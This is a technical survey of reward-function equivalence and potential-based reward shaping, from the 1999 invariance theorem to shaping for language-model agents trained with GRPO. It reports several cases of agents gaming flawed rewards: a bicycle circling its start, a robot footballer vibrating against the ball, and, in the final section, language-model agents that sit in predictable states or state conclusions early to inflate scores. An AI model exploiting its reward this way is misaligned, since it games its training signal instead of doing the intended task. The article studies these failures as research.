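# Which reward functions are interchangeable: policy-preserving transformations and what reward learning leaves undetermined

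## Rewards, policies and what it means for two rewards to be equivalent

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent is a program that learns to maximise the sum of these numbers. The rule is easy to write down for a board game but hard for most practical tasks. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that engineers usually have to learn the reward from data, even for a robot that uses camera images to push a peg into a hole. The data are typically demonstrations of good behaviour or human judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

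Many rewards make the same behaviour best, so the data used to learn a reward often fit several of them equally well. This is often harmless, because these rewards would all train the same agent. But two rewards that make the same behaviour best in one environment can differ in every other way, and the differences may appear only when somebody uses the learned reward with a weaker learning algorithm or in a different environment.

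### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, a transition law $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probabilities of the next state $s'$, a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The environment is everything in this list except the reward function.

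In a small example, an agent starts in A on a path that leads through B to a goal G. In A, "walk" leads to B and "wait" leaves the agent in A. In B, "walk" leads to G and gives a reward of 1, while "back" leads to A. Every other step gives a reward of 0. G is terminal, so the agent stays there and receives 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

A run through the environment, $\xi = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$, is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

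$$g(\xi) = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

Walking straight to the goal from A pays 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, for a return of 0.9. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ onwards. The action value and the advantage are

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

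$Q$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards, and the advantage is how much better or worse that is than following $\pi$ throughout. The policy's overall value is its expected return over starting states, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu_0}[V^\pi(s_0)]$.

The optimal value function satisfies $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ comes from the formula above with $V^*$ in place of $V^\pi$. In the example, walking from B earns 1 immediately, while going back and returning earns only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so $V^*(\text{B}) = 1$. From A the agent needs one more step, so $V^*(\text{A}) = 0.9$. The remaining values follow from these two.

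| State | Action | Next state | Reward | $Q^*$ | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | walk | B | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A | wait | A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| B | walk | G | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | back | A | 0 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

An action's optimal advantage is zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call a policy optimal only if it takes optimal actions in every state, including states it never visits. This definition is slightly stricter than maximising $J$. If the agent started in B, a policy that walks in B and waits in A would maximise $J$ because it never reaches A, but it would not be optimal under this definition.

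Regret measures what a wrong reward costs. Suppose $R$ is the true reward and somebody uses a learned reward to choose a policy $\hat\pi$ from a set $\Pi$ of available ones. The regret is

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\hat\pi),$$

with both terms computed under the true reward. In the example, each wait in A costs 0.09, discounted to the time when it happens. An agent that waits for ever pays $0.09 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 0.9$, which is everything there was to earn. An agent that tosses a coin in A between walking and waiting, and always walks in B, earns about 0.82 and has a regret of about 0.08. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use the same quantity in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to decide when an agent has made a mistake, but they multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so their figure for the agent that waits for ever would be 0.09. Regrets from different papers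 are comparable only after a check of such conventions.

### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produced the behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy, but people make mistakes. A reward can also have many optimal policies, because a state may have several optimal actions. Skalse and Abate therefore consider only which actions an optimal policy takes and ignore how it splits its probability among them.

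A Boltzmann-rational policy makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. It chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta A^*(s,a)\right),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. (Some papers write $Q^*$ instead of $A^*$. The two differ by $V^*(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state and cancels.) With $\beta = 10$, such an agent walks about 71% of the time in A and 87% of the time in B, because going back from B is the more expensive error.

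The entropy-regularised policy, called the maximum causal entropy policy in much of the literature, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities and $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. The solution is again an exponential rule, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$, but with a "soft" action value that replaces the maximum over later actions by a smoothed one:

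$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q_\alpha(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right].$$

A Boltzmann-rational agent rates each action as if it would act perfectly from then on, although it won't, whereas the entropy-regularised policy accounts for its own later randomness and the bonus for it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, which corresponds to $\beta = 10$, and no bonus once the agent reaches G, it walks only about 62% of the time in A and 78% in B, because lingering on the path now has some value. Skalse and Abate defend this as a model of people with the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections, because someone who expects to make mistakes will avoid plans in which mistakes have bad consequences.

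### Two ways of learning a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to model human and animal learning and to find rewards for building agents. An agent could also be built by copying the demonstrator's policy, but the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes them as saying that a reward is often a more parsimonious description. In the idealised version, the learner knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy, picks one of the three models above, and searches for a reward whose policy under that model matches the demonstrator's. Even a perfect match does not determine a unique reward. For the entropy-regularised model, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026)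 describes the remaining freedom as a state-dependent potential.

The other route asks people to compare. A person sees two stretches of behaviour, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$, and picks the better one, and the learner fits a reward that makes the recorded choices likely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the common model of these choices, which reduces to

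$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta\,[g(\zeta_2) - g(\zeta_1)]\bigr)}.$$

The labeller makes more mistakes when the returns are close. For example, one stretch goes from B to the goal, with return 1, and another goes from B back to A and then to the goal, with return 0.81. With $\beta = 10$, the labeller prefers the first about 87% of the time. Since the fitted reward can then be used to train a policy, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats some methods of this kind as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning that uses comparisons instead of plain trajectories. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the reward that explains the observed behaviour or feedback is generally not unique.

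### Three senses of "equivalent"

Non-uniqueness matters only if the remaining rewards differ in an important way. The literature uses "equivalent" for several relations, some much stronger than others.

The weakest sense of equivalence is that two rewards have the same optimal policies under one given transition law and discount. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) uses the word in this sense. Suppose each wait in A in the example now gives a reward of −1. Waiting was already worse than walking, so the optimal policy is still to walk in both places, and the old and new rewards are equivalent in this sense.

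However, the two rewards rank the other policies differently. Under the original reward, the agent that tosses a coin in A earns 0.82, while an agent that shuttles between A and B forever earns 0. With the penalty for waiting, the coin-tossing agent earns about −0.09 and the shuttling agent, which never waits, still earns 0, so their ranking reverses.

To rule this out, the two rewards must order policies the same way, meaning that $J_1(\pi) \geq J_1(\pi')$ exactly when $J_2(\pi) \geq J_2(\pi')$, for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Rewards with the same ordering have the same optimal policies, but rewards with the same optimal policies can order other policies differently, as the penalty for waiting shows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often do not find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering and not just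 the optimal policies.

Both relations are tied to a single environment, and Gleave and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. A user ranks three reachable states, and the learned reward swaps the bottom two. The agent goes to the user's favourite state and appears perfectly aligned. If that state becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to the one the user likes least. Testers cannot detect the error by observing the trained agent only in its original environment.

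The strongest sense therefore demands the same behaviour in every environment. How much freedom it leaves depends on how one spells out "every environment":

- Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that depend only on the state, and require the same optimal policies for all action sets, transition laws and discounts. Only positive scaling and a constant added to every state survive. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states are the same incentives in different units.
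- Amin and colleagues (2017) add a known task reward to the person's unknown one, as when a car must park and also be courteous to pedestrians. Doubling the weight on courtesy now changes the trade-off against parking, so scaling is no longer harmless and only the constant remains.
- Gleave and colleagues fix the discount and let the reward depend on the whole step. They count two rewards as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, for some function $\Phi$ of the state. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999).

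The condition in the last case guarantees that two rewards have the same optimal policies under all transition laws and starting states, but some pairs of rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment do not meet it. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state gives any reward. One reward function gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state, and the other swaps the two amounts. The action's average reward is positive under any transition law, so under both functions a policy does better exactly when it takes that action more often, with later occasions discounted. The two functions therefore rank policies the same way in every environment, but no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other. To limit equivalence to exactly scaling and shaping, Skalse and Abate need a stronger requirement, that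 the two functions rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state the same way, including distributions that no policy could produce in any environment.

### What the reward may depend on

The three results above differ partly because they use different kinds of reward. In both papers by Amin and Singh (the later one with Jiang), the reward depends only on the state, $r(s)$, while Gleave and colleagues use the whole step, $R(s,a,s')$. Another common form, $r(s,a)$, depends on the state and action. The shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ contains the next state, so it can turn one $r(s)$ into another across all environments only if $\Phi$ is constant, in which case it adds the same number everywhere. That is why Amin and Singh find a constant where Gleave and colleagues find a whole function of the state. But in a fixed environment where the action determines the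 next state, as on the path, any shaping term can be written as part of an $r(s,a)$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) accordingly give separate conditions for action-independent rewards in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

The path example needs at least $r(s,a)$, because in B one action earns a reward and the other doesn't. Adding a state between B and G that gives a reward of 1, adjusted for the delay, would let us use $r(s)$ instead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues accept the choice between these forms as a formality when somebody designs a task, but not when learning from data, since the observer may have no data about the extra states.

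Going from $R(s,a,s')$ to $r(s,a)$ is a matter of averaging over the next state:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')\right].$$

The two rewards give every policy the same expected return, but only under the transition law $\tau$ used for the averaging. On the path, walking from A never leaves the agent in A, so setting $R(\text{A}, \text{walk}, \text{A}) = 10$ changes nothing. If the path is slippery and walking from A leaves the agent there half the time, the best policy under the original reward is still to walk in both A and B. Under the altered reward, each attempt to leave A earns 5 on average, which raises the value of A to about 34. The best action in B is then to go back, so the agent never walks to the goal.

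With rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, this pair could not arise, because walking from A would have a single reward. Restricting rewards to this form therefore removes ambiguity, but it assumes that the true reward does not depend on where the agent ends up.

In practice, these distinctions raise four questions in order. Anyone about to edit the path reward, for instance by penalising waits, must first ask whether the edit is safe under the transition laws the agent may face. If the reward came from data, the second question is what the data determined. An optimal demonstrator who always walks shows that waiting is no better than walking, but the two could be equally good, and if waiting is worse, the demonstrations do not show by how much. The third question is whether this is enough for the reward's intended use. For an optimiser that reliably finds the best policy, it is enough to know that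 waiting is worse, but for one that stops at a middling policy, the size of the gap may also matter. The last question is whether the answers still hold where the path is slippery or the discount is no longer 0.9.

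## Changing a reward safely when the environment is unknown

An agent on the path earns nothing until it reaches G, so it has little to learn from early in training. An engineer might want to add a reward for reaching B. This is called reward shaping, and the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building complex behaviour in animals out of simple steps. If the engineer knows the transition law, they can solve the task with and without the addition and compare the answers. Often they don't, so they need an addition that is harmless under any transition law.

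In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell prove that adding a potential shaping term $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward $R$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for every $R$ and every transition law. Conversely, they prove that if $F$ does not have this form, then for some transition law and some $R$, adding $F$ makes a suboptimal policy optimal. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a result similar to the first in operations research in 1975, under the name "transformation method", and also described changes to the transition law that preserve the optimal policy.

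### Why potential shaping is safe

The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, like a height on a map. Each step pays the agent the discounted height of the state it enters, minus the height of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory, what the agent receives for entering a state cancels against what it pays for leaving it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

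The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0 as $T$ grows, because $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. Over an endless trajectory, shaping therefore changes the return by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, wherever the agent goes. Averaging over the trajectories that start in $s$ gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s).$$

In any state, all actions lose the same amount of value, so the best action remains the best. This holds for any transition law because the terms cancel on each trajectory separately.

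This is more than the theorem requires. Every policy's overall value falls by the same amount, the average of $\Phi$ over starting states, so shaping changes neither the ordering of policies nor any policy's regret. If someone stops training early with a policy 0.05 short of the optimum under the shaped reward, that policy is also 0.05 short of the optimum under the original reward.

On the path, let $\Phi(\text{B}) = 0.5$ and $\Phi(\text{A}) = \Phi(\text{G}) = 0$. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from a plain bonus of 0.5 for arriving at B.

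| Step | Original reward | With shaping | With plain bonus | $Q^*$ with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, walk to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| A, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B, walk to G | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B, back to A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.31 |

Shaping adds reward when the agent reaches B and subtracts 0.5 when it leaves B by either exit. Both action values in B fall by 0.5, those in A do not change, and the best policy is still to walk in both A and B.

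The theorem holds for any potential $\Phi$, but some potentials help more than others. If $\Phi = V^*$, the potential is 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 in G, and the four shaped rewards become 0, −0.09, 0 and −0.19. These are the optimal advantages of the four actions. An agent with this reward doesn't need to look ahead, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. People who need shaping don't know $V^*$, but a rough estimate of it is a sensible potential, and Ng, Harada and Russell built theirs that way.

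### Why other additions are not

The plain bonus looks almost the same as shaping in the table, but it doesn't penalize leaving B. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever gets 0.5 on every other step, for a return of $0.5/(1-0.81) \approx 2.63$. Walking to the goal gets the bonus once and then the reward of 1, for a return of $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$, so the best policy is now to turn back at B every time.

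Engineers have run into this problem in practice. The best-known case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* comes from Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal but lost nothing when it moved off again, so it ended up circling its starting point, on loops 20 to 50 metres in radius. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure in which a robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball vibrates against it and never shoots. Without discounting, Parr's rule of thumb is that the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero. With discounting, a loop of $L$ steps from $s$ back to $s$ adds $(\gamma^L - 1)\Phi(s)$ under potential shaping, and the added rewards over the rest of the trajectory offset this amount.

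A smaller bonus would have done no harm on the path, because cycling beats finishing only when the bonus exceeds about 0.21. But that threshold depends on the transition law, the discount and the true reward, and if these are unknown, no bonus is small enough to guarantee that it does no harm. Suppose the bonus for arriving at B is $b$, however small, and the environment has two routes from A to G, a direct step and a route through B. Let the true reward be $b/2$ for the direct step and 0 for everything else. The direct step is best under the true reward, but with the bonus the route through B earns $b$, which is more than the direct step's $b/2$.

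The same trick defeats every addition that is not potential shaping. For simplicity, let $F$ depend only on the two states and be 0 once the agent is in G. For any states $s$ and $s'$, compare a direct step from $s$ to G with a detour through $s'$. If the two always collected the same total, then

$$F(s,s') + \gamma F(s',\text{G}) = F(s,\text{G}),$$

and choosing $\Phi(s) = -F(s,\text{G})$ would turn this into $F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. So if $F$ is not potential shaping, the totals differ for some pair of states. A true reward that favours the poorer route by half the difference then makes that route optimal, and adding $F$ reverses the choice. An $F$ that pays differently for two actions with the same next state fails in the same way, with the two actions in place of the two routes.

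This construction assumes that the environment might allow a step from any state to any other, and that the true reward can be anything. Engineers usually know more than that. For example, they know that a robot cannot jump across a room. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) lets the engineer rule out some steps as impossible. It proves that potential shaping is still the only safe addition as long as the remaining steps have "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever a state can lead to either of two different next states, one action can lead to the first and a different action can lead to the second. Some condition like this is necessary, because an agent that never has a choice is optimal under any reward.

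The path satisfies this condition, so even a complete map of it doesn't allow any more additions that are safe for every reward. The waiting penalty in the earlier example was safe because the original reward function rewarded the agent only at the goal. If it had given a small reward for waiting, the penalty could have changed which action was best. More changes are safe when the engineer knows both the reward and the environment, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterise that larger class.

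### Scaling and constants

Multiplying the reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies every policy's value by $c$, so the ordering of policies stays the same. Scaling does affect an entropy-regularised agent, because it changes the weight of the reward relative to the bonus for randomness. The converse theorem does not rule scaling out, because it concerns a fixed $F$ that must work for every $R$. Scaling adds $(c-1)R$, which depends on $R$. Scaling is not a special case of potential shaping, although the online notes *Inverse RL* list it as one. Doubling the path reward adds 0.9 to the return of an agent that walks to the goal and nothing to the return of one that waits, while a shaping term adds the same amount to both.

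Adding a constant $c$ to every step is a special case of shaping, with $\Phi(s) = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in all states, including the terminal one. With $c = 0.2$, an agent that has reached G must therefore keep receiving 0.2 per step forever. Every policy's return then increases by 2.0, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding 0.2 per step in a typical training loop changes the best policy, because the loop stops when the agent reaches G. Waiting in A forever now earns $0.2/0.1 = 2.0$, while walking to the goal earns $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.28$, so the agent learns never to finish. Positive constants below about 0.11 would be harmless here, but as with the bonus, that threshold is specific to this environment. A negative constant can instead encourage the agent to end the episode quickly by any exit. The path has only one exit, so a penalty per step does no harm, but if A also had a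 pit beside it that ended the episode, a penalty of more than 1 per step would make jumping in the best policy.

### Episodes that end

The constant is an example of a general problem with shaping in tasks that end. When the program ends the trajectory at a terminal state, the sum above still contains $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where and when the episode ended. Setting $\Phi$ to 0 at every terminal state removes this term. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, credit this rule for episodic tasks to Grześ (2017), and the 1999 theorem already imposes it on the absorbing state when there is no discounting.

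Setting $\Phi(\text{G}) = -2$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere on the path breaks the rule. The last step then gives a reward of $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, so the agent does better by never finishing. The program stops at G, so the agent never receives the 0.2 per step that would have made up the loss. Following the rule also fixes the problem caused by adding the constant. With $\Phi = -2$ in A and B and $\Phi(\text{G}) = 0$, each step before the last gains 0.2 and the last gains 2.0. Walking to the goal then has a return of 2.9, and waiting has a return of 2.0. The gap is 0.9, as in the original task.

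An episode that runs out of time, however, has not reached a terminal state, so its last state keeps its potential, and a discounted part of that potential remains in the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use a limit of 324 steps and a discount of 0.99, which leaves about 4% of the last state's potential. The comparison between two policies can then shift by at most about 8% of the largest potential. With a limit of 50 steps, about 60% of the last state's potential would remain. Subtracting that potential from the payoff for ending there removes the error exactly, as in the finite-horizon version of the theorem in *Reward Shaping*.

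### Potentials that change during training

The cancellation still holds if $\Phi$ changes over time. If the potential at time $t$ is $\Phi_t$, the addition $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$ still sums to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, a result that Jenner and colleagues attribute to Devlin and Kudenko (2012) and rederive in their framework. The terms cancel because the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the potential added when it entered.

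Updating $\Phi$ between the two moments breaks this. Say the agent enters B when $\Phi(\text{B})$ is 0.5 and leaves after an update has lowered it to 0.2. It receives 0.45 on entering and loses $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ on leaving, for a net gain of 0.27. If this happened on every visit, it would amount to a plain bonus of 0.27, which is above the threshold of 0.21, so the agent would cycle.

A potential must also not depend on the policy. Shaping changes the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so if $\Phi(s_0)$ is higher for some policies than for others, shaping can change their order. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that revise their training signal during learning and restricts the guarantees to those that add a term to the task reward. The guarantees do not cover a reward model that replaces the task reward and is retrained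 during learning. A potential that depends on the current step of a plan, however, is a fixed function once the state includes that step.

### What is optimal and what gets learned

The theorem is about the policies that maximise the reward. It does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find one of them, or find one sooner.

The effect of potential-based shaping on learning is known exactly for the Q-learning family of algorithms, which keep a table of estimated action values and adjust an entry after each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that two such learners, given the same experiences, make identical adjustments at every step if one receives shaping rewards and starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$, while the other receives no shaping rewards but has the potential added to its starting table, giving $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$.

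The first step on the path shows why. Suppose the shaped learner starts with zeros everywhere and the agent walks from A to B. The shaped learner gets a reward of 0.45 and still values B at 0, so its error is 0.45. The other learner gets a reward of 0 but already values B at 0.5, so its error is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. By induction, both learners make equal changes at every step, so their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Any rule that picks actions using only the differences between values within a state, as nearly all the common ones do, therefore behaves identically for both learners.

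For learners of this type, potential shaping amounts to setting the initial value estimates, and Wiewiora advises anyone using a table to set them there directly. A potential that is too low can therefore do the same harm as initial values that are too low. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, such values can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

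The experiments in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) used potentials close to the true values. In the first, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since a move gains roughly 0.8 squares, a natural estimate of the value is $\Phi_0(s) = -\text{distance}/0.8$, where the distance to the goal counts horizontal and vertical squares. Ng, Harada and Russell compared $\Phi_0$, half of $\Phi_0$ and no shaping. In a second task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. They reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time. Neither grid had obstacles that would have made the distance misleading.

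In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a much harder problem, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to run. They started from a basic reward for following speed commands smoothly and added three terms for good posture: an upright body, a set height and symmetrical legs. One version included these terms directly in the reward at every step, and the other used them as potentials. They ran each version, and the basic reward alone, ten times.

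Potential shaping sped up learning only marginally, and its main benefit was reliability. The variance between the ten runs ended at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct terms and 2.025 for the basic reward. Varying the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value also changed the results far less with potentials than with direct terms. The direct terms kept the robot closer to the specified height of 0.60 metres. It ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct terms and 0.639 metres with potentials.

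The guarantee did not quite cover these runs, however, because Jeon and colleagues dropped the discount from the shaping term after finding that it made learning unstable. They used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the agent discounted at 0.99. This equals correct shaping plus a bonus of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ on every arrival, which is 1% of the new state's potential. On the path, where the discount is 0.9, the same shortcut would leave a bonus of 0.05 for each arrival at B, well under the 0.21 that causes trouble. The shortcut may well be harmless in a given task, but confirming this requires checking that task.

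Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how shaping affects learning when the guarantee holds, apart from the small time-limit error. Their agent crosses a 9×9 grid with a barrier that has one opening. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and entering the lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only the 7×7 or 5×5 squares around it and has no memory. They compared no shaping, a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and a potential based on the shortest path around the barrier, with ten runs of three million steps for each condition. As a control, they also gave a bonus whenever the straight-line potential rose and subtracted nothing when it fell, as the bicycle's reward did. The table gives the average area under the success curve, where 1 would mean success from the start of training.

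| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |

None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went round in loops. Among the safe rewards, the choice of potential made a large difference. The shortest-path potential helped with lava because it led the agent to the opening, which the unshaped agent struggled to find. The straight-line potential, which points at the barrier, gave no measurable benefit in any of the four settings, and it made learning significantly slower with the wall and the small view.

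The straight-line potential also sent more agents into the lava. Both potentials are negative and rise to 0 at the goal, and the rule for terminal states sets them to 0 in lava as well. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards even out over a whole episode, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that has barely started learning responds to the immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, 53% of training episodes under the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% without shaping. The theorem does not guarantee safe behavior during training, which matters when training a real robot, for instance.

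One failure remains unexplained. With the wall and the small view, 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs got stuck in loops and never learned, although every unshaped run learned. A negative potential gives a small positive reward, $(\gamma-1)\Phi$, for each step spent standing still, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. This reward does not seem to explain the failures, because 2 of 10 runs still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar made it negative by raising the potential by 1 everywhere except at terminal states. They suggest that the agent's value estimates may have been unable to track a potential that depends on squares it cannot see, but they did not test this.

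### Shaping for language-model agents

Language models now act as agents in tasks with many steps. Two common test beds are ALFWorld, which consists of household chores described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ALFWorld the reward comes only at the end, for success, and WebShop likewise scores only the finished purchase, so developers have turned to shaping. Many of them train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the program scores attempt $i$, with total reward $R_i$, by

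$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

A proper potential has no effect on these scores. All attempts start in the same state, so without discounting, shaping adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each, and subtracting the mean removes it. To provide guidance, shaping has to affect the scores of individual steps, but then the cancellation no longer prevents it from changing what the agent learns.

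*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that even a small added reward can disrupt training. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and a rule scores the prediction between 0 and 1. Each step then adds 0.1 times the change in this score to the reward. These additions sum to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Yet training broke down in every run that kept the added reward under the standard normalisation, and eleven runs collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents found situations where nothing surprising happens and stayed there, so they ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

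The score depends on the agent's own predictions, so it is not a function of the environment's state and the 1999 theorem does not apply. Dividing by the standard deviation did more damage. When all attempts in a group fail, their task rewards are equal and only the small shaping rewards differ. Four failed attempts with shaping totals of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 get normalised scores of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the shaping rewards ten times smaller gives the same scores, because the standard deviation shrinks with them. Wang confirmed this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, all of which ended with success rates of 1% or less. In these runs the program normalised the rewards of single steps, so the bound on the total had no effect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the agent back to the level of training without the extra reward.

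Normalisation is less of a concern in other conditions. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses GRPO for conversations with several turns and proves that, as the group grows, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the average update without changing its direction. This is positive scaling again, and it is harmless for the same reason. The remaining bias shrinks as one over the group size. In the analysis, however, every attempt has the same number of turns. If attempts can end early, subtracting a mean from each step's reward amounts to adding a constant before termination, which creates the incentives described above. If an agent rarely succeeds, a large group helps only when some of its attempts succeed, and Wang saw collapses at every group size tried.

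Other methods reward a difference without claiming the guarantee. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can run code to crop or enlarge an image. It reads out the model's answer before and after the model uses the tool, and rewards the change in correctness. When the reward was instead the sum of the two scores, the model could raise both by writing its conclusion early. That version improved fastest at first but ended below training with no such reward, and averaged 67.5% on five benchmarks, against 72.0% for the difference. Subtracting the earlier score plays the same role as the penalty for leaving B in the path example. But *TACO* also normalises the difference within the group and ignores it when it is negative, leaving the penalty to the reward for the final answer, so the terms need not cancel over an attempt.

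Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, estimate a potential for each observation by averaging the later rewards of all attempts that passed through it. A step's score includes the rise in potential from one observation to the next, normalised among actions taken from the same observation. A useful action can therefore earn credit even in a failed attempt. They state that this use of potentials does not have the invariance property. In ordinary shaping, an error in $\Phi$ does no lasting harm because the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering. In *PGPO*, each rise is scored separately, so an overrated state keeps attracting the agent until the estimate improves.

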